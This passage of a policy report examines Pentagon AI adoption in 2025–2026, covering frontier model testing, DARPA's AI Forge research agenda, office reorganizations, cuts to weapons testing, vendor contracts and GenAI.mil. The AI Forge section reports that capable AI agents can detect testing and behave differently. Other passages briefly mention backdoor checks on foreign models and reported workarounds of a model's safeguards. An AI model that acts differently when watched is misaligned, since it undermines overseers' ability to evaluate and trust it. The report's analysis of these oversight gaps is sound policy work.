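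### Tests of frontier models

The White House gave the leading role in testing frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. CAISI was to work with developers and other agencies to find out whether the most capable models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It was also to examine foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behavior.

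CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it also published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center takes this as proof of a working evaluation program but found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy AI. Because all three models are foreign, these publications reveal little about tests of American models, and developers may have good reasons to keep those tests confidential.

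These tests would not show whether a commander can trust a model, because a model that is no help to a terrorist can still misread a satellite image. The White House left it mostly to the Pentagon to judge military reliability, and the Pentagon's proving ground has not yet appeared.

Control of the center has meanwhile moved toward the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, reflecting the government's switch from "artificial" to "super" intelligence. In Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’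 means for the Pentagon* (2026), some experts called the new term more aspirational than accurate.

The plan also assigned the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how quickly the United States and its rivals adopt AI for national security. Any such comparison would probably be secret.

### Research on interpretability, control and robustness

In the research section, the White House acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict and risky to rely on when lives are at stake. The White House therefore asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, to start a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

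The AI Forge program carries out a recommendation in the Action Plan. In January 2026, its organizers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. The workshop led to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda published in June that quotes the recommendation. DARPA argues that companies neglect the problems on the agenda because solving them brings no quick commercial return. Universities can propose short projects, and the program promises them access to powerful models and computing.

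The agenda has three parts:

- Interpretability means making a system's behavior understandable to people. One task is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of actions, without access to the model's internals.
- Control means keeping a system to its operators' intent. DARPA wants models that recognize the limits of their competence and ask a person for help when the stakes are high. It also wants barriers that stop an AI agent from leaking data between classification levels.
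- Robustness means that a system keeps working when an opponent deliberately tries to fool or disrupt it.

One of the control items bears on everything the Pentagon tests. DARPA warns that current benchmarks do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in real use, partly because a capable agent can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Success in a competitive demonstration, the method Hegseth's acquisition overhaul favors, is therefore weaker evidence of real-world performance for an AI agent than for a radio or a truck.

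AI Forge has recruited universities but shows no results yet. An undated page for its research forum, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published outcomes, though it may be out of date. Still, the Pentagon made generative AI available to more than a million people before the research meant to make it dependable had produced public findings. This is tolerable when the AI is used to draft memos, but would be much harder to defend if it were used to choose targets.

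The White House also suggested a hackathon at which academics would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. It is unclear whether one has taken place.

### Incident response

The incident response recommendations address AI failures that disrupt critical services. NIST and CAISI were to help include AI in the standards and equipment of response teams. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was to revise its playbooks so that security officers consult AI officers during incidents. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence were to encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities, continuing work under a June 2025 executive order on cybersecurity.

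It is unclear how far agencies have carried out any of these three recommendations. Trump has signed NSPM-12, but the Wilson Center describes that memorandum as covering cloud security and cyber governance for national security systems, which is a broader subject. The recommendations also omit the kind of incident most specific to the military, such as a vision model mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. Nothing in this part of the plan requires anyone to record such an error or warn other units that use the same model.

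### The recommendation on Responsible AI

The AI Action Plan tells the Pentagon to "continue to refine DOD’s Responsible AI and Generative AI Frameworks, Roadmaps, and Toolkits", with help from NIST and the Director of National Intelligence. This provision bears directly on the later debate about safeguards, but it appears under cybersecurity, outside the part on Pentagon adoption.

In July 2025, the Trump White House wanted the Pentagon to keep Responsible AI. It is less clear how much refinement it wanted. The wording better supports a broad reading that includes bias and accountability, because the Pentagon used "Responsible AI" as the name of the whole program. But the surrounding text concerns malicious inputs, such as poisoned training data, so an official could read the recommendation as covering only security.

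The Pentagon has kept its Responsible AI program but has fallen behind on it. The 2022 plan contained 64 tasks, and GAO found 29 of them unfinished in April 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). About 55 percent were therefore complete, against a target of 76 percent for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The CDAO tracked finished tasks but had no measure of whether they made AI more trustworthy. As of February 2026, it had filled three of the ten posts authorized for this work, a figure also reported in Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

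The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Pentagon stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump's second term began, and resumed in August 2025, a month after the plan came out. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) notes that CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit, the kind of product the White House asked the Pentagon to refine. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that they had problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's role and address the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both.

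The September 2026 software instruction includes benchmarks and monitoring for AI, which suggests that some refinement took place elsewhere in the Pentagon. But Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which cites the plan, had already redefined Responsible AI to include using models without company restrictions on lawful military uses.

### Supporters and critics

Some of the debate over the defense provisions concerns a reorganization that the White House never recommended. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the CDAO, which had reported directly to him, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes a memo in which Feinberg said the move directly implemented the plan's call for AI adoption. Supporters argued that it would connect laboratory research to use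 in the field. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the CDAO's predecessor, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority.

Another criticism is that the administration has not followed its own plan. Whitford and Dress (July 2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security now looked prescient, but that the White House had departed from the plan in responding to security vulnerabilities and had unsettled markets. The White House had proposed to evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers, but in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

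The Wilson Center is more favorable, praising the plan for treating energy, computing and models as one system. It blames slow construction on how hard it has become to build infrastructure in America. It also wants Congress to require regular public reports on all 103 recommendations. For the Pentagon, these would show basic facts such as whether anyone is working on the proving ground.

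## Reorganized AI, innovation and weapons-testing offices

Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, carried out several reorganizations between May 2025 and October 2026, though the White House did not call for one in its AI Action Plan. They moved the Pentagon's central AI office down a level, put one official in charge of six technology offices, and cut the staff of the office that independently oversees weapons tests. Reporting lines matter because an official who answers directly to the Secretary can raise a problem without first persuading a superior who may want the project to go ahead.

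| Office | Reported to in January 2025 | What changed | Reports to in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO | Deputy Secretary | Feinberg moved it on August 14, 2025 | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Defense Innovation Unit | Secretary, as Congress required | In January 2026 the under secretary gained supervision of its resources and administration | Secretary |
| Strategic Capabilities Office | Deputy Secretary | In January 2026 its director lost the rank of principal staff assistant, and the under secretary gained the same supervision | Deputy Secretary |
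| Operational test office | Secretary and Congress | Hegseth cut its staff on May 27, 2025 | Secretary and Congress |
| Manager for unmanned systems | Did not exist | Hegseth's Pentagon created the post in June 2026, under the Deputy Secretary | Secretary, since October 2026 |

### The CDAO under the research chief

The Pentagon had raised the AI office in its hierarchy before lowering it. In 2018 it placed the office's main predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under the chief information officer. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks replaced the center with the CDAO, which reported directly to her. She later said she had wanted an "empowered" AI chief, according to the Congressional Research Service. As Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025) explains, the CDAO could make policy, do research and buy technology,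 jobs the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries. Direct access to the deputy secretary presumably helped the office when those officials disagreed with it.

In August 2025 Feinberg put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Besides tying research to operations, Feinberg wanted the move to make clear who would maintain and pay for the Pentagon's main AI platforms. A defense official promised that the move would add no layers of review. Feinberg also gave Michael three tasks:

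- write an AI strategy within 60 days;
- propose changes to the CDAO's charter within three months;
- recommend within 120 days what to do with Advana, the Pentagon's largest data platform, and the Maven Smart System, the command and intelligence software that grew out of Project Maven.

The Pentagon's AI strategy is dated January 9, 2026, almost three months after Michael's deadline.

Critics mostly feared that the move would slow the Pentagon's AI work. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense that the move could work only if the armed services already had enough momentum to adopt AI without a powerful central office. Jack Shanahan, who had run the CDAO's predecessor, noted that Feinberg had not said what would happen to the CDAO's ties with the combatant commands, which had tested new AI tools with it in the field. Another former official thought the move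 could help if it made AI part of the Pentagon's ordinary business.

The critics' worry has a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials reportedly thought this had reduced the unit's influence. Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. But the predicted slowdown in adoption has not happened so far, at least for office work. More than a million people used GenAI.mil within months of its launch. Hegseth's personal support for AI may have mattered more than the CDAO's position in the department.

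The CDAO's leaders have changed more than once since the move. In January 2026 Hegseth appointed Cameron Stanley to run it, with a new team that included people from Amazon's cloud business, Databricks, Palantir and Meta, as DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026) reports. After Trump ordered the government-wide switch to the term "super intelligence" in September 2026, the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office but continued its programs and contracts.

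It has since become harder to find out who works there. An earlier version of the CDAO website named deputies for warfighting, intelligence and policy, and the directors of the Maven and data programs. By late November 2026 the site named only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andrew Mapes. According to an anonymous source in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven Smart System and several other senior posts were vacant. Pentagon spokespeople declined to say who ran Maven, which units around the world depend on to plan operations.

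Seven of the CDAO's ten Responsible AI posts were vacant six months after the move, but the public evidence does not show how many of those vacancies the move caused. The program's coordinating council had lapsed before Trump took office, so the reorganization did not start the neglect of Responsible AI, but it also did not give the program enough staff.

### One chief for six technology offices

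Hegseth extended Michael's authority in a Department of War memo of January 9, 2026, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*. He complained that too many organizations competed for the same mission and that companies did not know which one to approach. He made Michael the Pentagon's only chief technology officer and replaced three coordinating councils with a single group that Michael chairs.

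Michael now leads six offices. Besides DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the CDAO, they are:

- the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, often in secret;
- the Test Resource Management Center, which manages test facilities and develops testing technology;
- the Office of Strategic Capital, which steers private investment toward critical technologies.

Michael's control over the six offices varies. Congress wrote into law that the Defense Innovation Unit and the Strategic Capabilities Office report to the Secretary, so Hegseth could give Michael only general supervision of their strategy, budgets and administration. That still gives Michael considerable influence, because both offices depend on him for resources. He must also review all six offices every year and judge whether each has improved the military's advantage in war. The first reviews were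 due by July 8, 2026, and their results are unclear.

This arrangement weakens oversight because the official in charge of spreading AI through the military also supervises the center that manages test resources, and Hegseth wants him to remove obstacles to speed. The operational test office is outside the group, so it can still judge separately whether a weapon works. Hegseth did not mention Responsible AI in the memo or make it a measure of success in the annual reviews. His AI strategy, issued the same day, also set up a board under Michael that can waive requirements not set by statute.

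The Defense Innovation Unit, which wrote the 2021 Responsible AI guidelines, has had several changes of leadership. Doug Beck resigned as director in August 2025, and the reasons were not immediately clear, according to Albon (2025), in *Defense Innovation Unit head Doug Beck resigns*. Hegseth named Owen West to the post in January 2026. West reduced the unit's seven technology portfolios to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks connecting sensors to weapons). In October he took leave to run the office for unmanned systems and help set up the new Autonomous Warfare Command, and his deputy Travis Metz became acting director, according to Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*. It is unclear whether anyone at the unit still works on the guidelines.

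The Pentagon has also merged two outside advisory bodies, the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. Neither could stop a program, but the Defense Innovation Board proposed the AI ethics principles that Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in 2020. The merged board can do similar work if officials ask it to.

### Advana and the War Data Platform

The third January memo concerned data. Advana collects data from across the Pentagon's many separate systems, and it began as a tool for the comptroller, the Pentagon's chief financial officer. In the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), a memo on the Deputy Secretary's letterhead, the Pentagon concluded that six years of growth had made the program too complicated. The memo split it into three teams under the CDAO:

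- The War Data Platform team builds a common layer through which AI agents and other applications can reach the Pentagon's data.
- A financial team helps the comptroller pursue a clean audit of the whole department for fiscal 2028.
- An application team moves the remaining tools to the new platform or shuts them down.

The split gives the auditors their own engineers and some control, so they no longer have to compete with AI projects for attention. It also reflects a practical limit on AI. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) quotes Mapes as saying in May that the Pentagon's AI tools would not succeed until the department put its "data house in order".

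The CDAO had 60 days to plan the new platform and another 60 to define its formal requirements. There is little public evidence of how well the work is going, though in June CDAO (2026) announced that it would move GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching Pentagon policies, from the data platform to GenAI.mil.

A common data layer could make it easier to trace which data a model used, as the 2020 principles require, though it could also let a badly designed agent reach far more information than before. The memo called for security and auditability but assigned no one to check the AI applications that would use the data, and it gave the Responsible AI staff no part in the work.

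### What the test office does by law

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation took the deepest cut. Congress created it in 1983 after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The Senate approved the idea 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth signed by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

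The armed services run most of the tests on their own weapons. The central office oversees operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which show how well a weapon destroys its target and how well American equipment survives a hit. The office's director reports to the Secretary and to Congress, so a general who wants a weapon approved cannot order the office to soften its findings. The law requires the office to produce unclassified versions of its reports to Congress.

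This work covers AI only when it is part of a weapon or other program the office oversees. The office might therefore examine software that helps a drone recognize a tank, but it would not normally examine a chatbot that drafts memos.

### The order of May 27, 2025

Hegseth gave his reasons in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found that redundant work and work not required by statute were slowing the delivery of weapons. He limited the office to 15 military personnel and 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive. Dismissal notices were to go out and contractor support was to end within seven days. He put the office's senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to run it.

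Sources differ on how large the Pentagon's testing office was before the cuts. Military Times's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defense official who said the office had 94 staff, including 82 civilians. By that count, the new limit of 45 cut the office by slightly more than half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO counted 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled. By GAO's count, Hegseth eliminated about three-quarters of the civilian posts.

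GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the main independent study of the cut, breaks down the authorized civilian posts by unit:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
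| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to 89 rather than 126, perhaps because the table leaves out units that the office later abolished. The partial recovery mainly benefited cyber and space, while land warfare regained one of the 15 posts it had lost.

Hegseth claimed that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Most of that cannot come from civilian salaries, since eliminating 96 posts would save only about $29 million even at $300,000 each. The rest would have to come from contractors and other spending. The Pentagon refused to give Warren the internal review or any analysis behind the estimate, though it acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, had taken part. The public therefore cannot check the figure or see which functions the reviewers considered redundant.

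### The effects on oversight

The office keeps a list of programs whose testing it oversees. The list held between 237 and 266 programs from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cut did not cause all of this drop. The office told GAO that it had removed some programs because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because it judged they no longer needed oversight. But the timing looks bad for the Pentagon, which told Senator Elizabeth Warren on August 5, 2025 that the list had 251 programs. Two days later, the office removed 94 from its website, according to an earlier letter from her office.

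The remaining staff could not fully cover even the shorter list. Action officers, who each follow particular programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order interrupted a contract under which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, stored the data. The office also lost senior executives, who had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services, and replaced them with lower-ranking staff who did two jobs at once.

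Programs on the rapid "middle tier" pathway get the least attention from the testing office. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programs, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The law does not explicitly place these programs under the office's oversight, so the office can leave them out when it is short-staffed.

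The little direct evidence on AI testing is discouraging. The reorganization abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. In 2023 the office had worked with the CDAO and others on a workshop about testing AI and autonomy, and its annual report for fiscal 2025 still acknowledged that testers must keep up with both. It is unclear who took over the directorate's work or how many AI specialists remain. The office was never mainly responsible for the Responsible AI effort, but it was where an independent expert could check a claim that an AI-enabled weapon was "reliable". That job may now fall to an action officer who has too many programs and no training in machine learning.

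### Delay or early warning

The administration's case has some support. The services have their own testers, so a central office can duplicate their work, and GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes. In his November 2025 speech on acquisition, Hegseth said that the Pentagon would accept more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce operational risk, meaning the danger that troops go into battle without the equipment they need.

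This argument applies poorly to testing because a missed fault is itself an operational risk. If testers don't discover that a vision model fails in fog, troops will in combat. When Hegseth issued the order, a former official from Trump's first administration warned that so few people could not do everything the law requires of the office. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut "reckless and damaging". The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that repairing faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the Pentagon saves.

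Evidence from 2026 favors the critics on what causes delay. In July, GAO advised the Pentagon to start programs with mature technology, and the Pentagon agreed. This advice suggests that problems exist long before the final tests. In December 2025, GAO had found that Pentagon testing policies needed reform, partly because they brought testers in too late. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of that audit's 13 recommendations. Earlier testing could save time without giving up independence, but the order removed many of the testers needed to do it.

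There is less evidence on whether the cut has harmed anyone. GAO described a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify any that had. This is only weak reassurance, because the cut is recent and a smaller office will also document fewer faults. Warren's 2025 letter cited press reports that Hegseth had retaliated against the office for deciding to oversee Golden Dome, Trump's missile defense project. Hegseth's memo gives a different reason for the cut, and press reports alone do not establish his motive.

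Congress required the Pentagon, in the fiscal 2026 defense act, to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties. Congress then gave the office 60 days, in a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations law, to report on how the reorganization had affected testing. As of May 2026 the office had not delivered the report. By June, more than a year after the dismissals began, it was analyzing its own workforce and workload.

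### The withdrawn test reports

The office sent its annual report for fiscal 2025 to Congress on March 13, 2026. By July 31 it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its public website. Amy Henninger, its director by then, ordered them moved to a network that requires a military identity card, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The stated concern was that other countries could use AI to analyze the reports and find weaknesses in American weapons.

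The concern has some basis, because a model can combine minor details from many unclassified documents into something more revealing than any one of them. But removing old reports offers little protection, since foreign governments have had years to copy them. The Pentagon also carried out the removal poorly. As of August 17, the files were still available at their old addresses, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished them.

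Warren and Norcross argue that the removal conflicts with the law on unclassified reports. The law requires the director to give Congress a version without distribution restrictions, so the director may technically comply without posting anything online if Congress still receives that version. Either way, outside researchers lose one of their two main public sources on whether major weapons work. The other, GAO's annual assessment, focuses on cost, schedule and technology and would rarely show how often an AI-enabled weapon picked the wrong target.

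## The 2025 contracts with frontier AI developers

In the summer of 2025, soon after Hegseth cut the weapons-testing office, the Pentagon signed agreements with four companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available. These companies publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models, and until 2024 some of these policies prohibited much military work.

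### Policy changes in 2024 and early 2025

OpenAI explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024, when it deleted those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defending against drone attacks, so it evidently did not think the remaining ban covered that kind of defense.

In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use its model, Claude, for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, including early warning of military activity. The policy's bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious hacking still applied to these agencies.

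In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises on February 4, 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no general ban on military use in the policy it adopted in January 2025.

### Four agreements worth up to $200 million

OpenAI signed the first of these contracts in June 2025. On July 14 the Pentagon's central AI office announced similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The official notice, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), does not mention xAI but lists a San Francisco firm called AIQ Phase LLC. By elimination, xAI probably signed through that company.

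All four agreements are Other Transactions for prototypes, the flexible contracts that Hegseth had favored for software in March, so the parties could negotiate limits on use. If a prototype succeeds, the law can allow the Pentagon to give the same company a production contract without another competition, so even a small prototype agreement can be valuable.

At signing, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed to pay, $1,999,998 to each company, about $8 million in all. The agreements' combined ceilings, the most it could spend under them, were $800 million. NBC News described $2 million as the floor of each contract, with the rest depending on how each partnership went.

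HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, was last updated on March 31, 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, but its recorded potential value had risen by only one dollar. Under a separate one-year agreement, Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defense command, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. Public records can lag, and the Pentagon also buys AI through other companies, so these sums understate its total spending on the four developers' models. They still show that the $200 million reported in headlines was a limit, and that OpenAI, at least, was far below it.

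The stated purposes of the contracts were broad, and none ruled out work close to combat. Each company was to develop prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in both warfighting and office work. The CDAO wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model might search databases and then draft a report. Anthropic planned to build prototypes adapted with Pentagon data and to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

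### Objections to the awards

xAI's award drew the most criticism. Days before the announcement its chatbot, Grok, had posted antisemitic tirades that the company struggled to control. Planning for the contracts had begun under Biden, and Glenn Parham, a technical lead at the CDAO until March 2025, told NBC News that nobody had discussed xAI with him before he left. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon about the chatbot's record, xAI's access to sensitive data and whether Musk had benefited improperly from his time in government, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025).

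Parham's account shows that xAI joined late but does not explain why. An ordinary reason to include the company would be that it had released a much stronger model, Grok 4, in the week before the award. The tirades raise a more practical concern, since a developer that cannot predict how its model will behave in public will struggle to vouch for it in a military headquarters.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to all four awards. She argued that the Pentagon had always required independent assessment of military and safety-critical systems and was now accepting commercial popularity in its place. She accepted that some research contracts might not need such checks but thought these did, because the Pentagon had announced them as work on critical national security problems. The Pentagon committed $2 million to each company, so the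 early work may well have been the kind of research that does not need them. Her objection is stronger once a prototype enters daily use, and the public notices do not specify what tests it would have to pass first.

### What is known of the usage terms

The award notices also contain no limits on how the Pentagon may use the models. Public information about such limits comes from the companies. OpenAI (2025) said when announcing its agreement that all uses must be consistent with its usage policies, and gave health care for service members, data on procurement programs and cyber defense as examples of uses. Anthropic cited its "strict usage policies" as a reason Claude suited sensitive work, but did not list what they forbade. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company's Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

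In 2025, the Pentagon bought models from at least two companies whose policies restricted how it could use them. Hegseth's demand that suppliers accept any lawful use came later, in his January 2026 AI strategy.

### How Claude reached classified networks

Claude was already on classified systems when Anthropic signed its agreement. A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so staff cannot open a chatbot's website from it. Instead, a copy of the model has to run on computers that the government has approved for classified data and connect to the software that holds that data.

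In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon supplied the computing, and Palantir supplied approved software that intelligence and defense staff already used. Claude worked inside that software, where it could summarize reports or search large collections of documents. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refused less often when given classified material.

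In July 2025, Anthropic wrote that Palantir had integrated Claude "into mission workflows on classified networks". *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) attributes Claude's wide use in the Pentagon to this partnership and says the Pentagon separately used Anthropic's technology to analyze imagery and other intelligence.

OpenAI's models also had a path onto classified systems. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) notes that Microsoft's cloud service for them had won approval at the highest classification level months before OpenAI's June award. Replacing Claude would still take work, because analysts had built their routines around using it in Palantir's software. Engineers would have to connect another model to the same data and tools, adjust instructions written for Claude, and check that the results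 were at least as good.

The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products in early 2026, after the two sides fell out over usage terms. In September, officials still expected to need until October to move the last classified work to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That put the migration at about seven months, even though officials had fast-tracked it. This was a real disruption, though replacing a weapon or a satellite would take longer.

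### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff work on unclassified networks, and until late 2025 few of them had an approved frontier model. Some headquarters and combatant commands could use several models through an Army service run by the company Ask Sage. Others used models that Pentagon laboratories had adapted. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior research official, estimated that roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump's second term began.

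On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website offering commercial AI models to about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Hegseth announced it in a message to the whole workforce, which described uses including doing research and writing documents (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). According to Joint Base San Antonio, some staff doubted that the tool was legitimate until the message and posters around the Pentagon reassured them.

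GenAI.mil launched with only one model, Google's Gemini. The Pentagon had cleared the site for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as some technical and personnel records. Staff could take free training. Google Search results give the model current information and users something to check, but the model can still misread a source or choose a bad one. The Pentagon therefore went too far when it claimed, in CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), that checking answers against Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable".

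Grok and ChatGPT went live on GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, both later than planned. The Pentagon had promised Grok for "early 2026", according to an article carried by JTNC, a Pentagon center for military networking. It announced ChatGPT in February without a date, and in June Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported an early July target in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. Officials had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan, as Vincent (2026) explained in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

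The Pentagon's main AI site therefore depended on a single supplier for almost nine months, even though the department had signed agreements with four. One official told Vincent that the Pentagon was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock" (dependence on one company). The August additions made that claim more plausible for office work.

Usage grew quickly:

| Date of report, 2026 | Reported use of GenAI.mil |
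|---|---|
| February | More than 1 million people since launch |
| April | More than 1.2 million |
| Mid-June | 1.5 million |
| Late June | More than 1.6 million |
| September 23 | 1.7 million, about 500,000 of them nearly every day |
| September 24 | More than 2 million in one week |

The last two figures conflict. Mazol's 1.7 million included everyone who had ever used the site, but Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher number for a single week, also from a senior official. The officials may have used data from different dates or counted users differently. Mazol's figure of half a million regular users is probably the most useful of these numbers, because the 1.7 million total includes people who tried the site once in December. The half a million figure means about one in six of the 3 million people with access used generative AI almost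 daily.

The 1,775% increase that the Pentagon advertised in June also matches growth from his starting figure of 80,000 users to 1.5 million. The CDAO credited the site with cutting many tasks "from months to days", but it published no comparison of the same task with and without AI.

The work is mostly clerical, though an error in a logistics plan can leave a unit without fuel. The Pentagon expected ChatGPT to help with documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave travel forms as an example.

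Mazol said at a conference in September that the Pentagon would put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into its most restricted programs. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, warned there that the department lacked the computing capacity to put AI in everything. He wanted staff to match the size of the model to the task, which would lower the cost of each answer.

### Usage policies at the end of 2025

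The four companies' published policies differed considerably on weapons and surveillance. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's current policy dated from October 2025, Anthropic's from September 2025 and xAI's from January 2025. Google's generative AI policy dated from December 2024 and applied alongside the principles it revised in February 2025.

| Company | Weapons | Surveillance | Room for government work |
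|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones | No facial recognition databases without consent; no live biometric identification in public places for police | National security and intelligence uses needed OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic | No producing or designing weapons | No tracking of people's location, emotions or communications without consent; no battlefield management | Anthropic could agree exceptions with government customers |
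| Google | No general ban | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent | Google could make exceptions where public benefits clearly outweighed harms |
| xAI | No weapons of mass destruction and no serious harm to human life; conventional weapons not named | No specific ban, but users had to obey the law and respect privacy | No separate rule for the military |

OpenAI and Anthropic had the strictest written rules, but both left room for exceptions. Read literally, Anthropic's and Google's policies would have ruled out much of what intelligence agencies do, because almost no target of foreign intelligence consents to monitoring. Anthropic's exception for foreign intelligence removed that obstacle but kept surveillance of Americans off limits. A company's published policy is therefore only a rough guide to what it allowed the Pentagon to do, which also depended on the negotiated terms.

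xAI's ban on seriously harming human life could in principle cover any lethal weapon. It is doubtful that xAI meant it that way, since the company was selling Grok to the military and its policy said nothing specific about armed forces.

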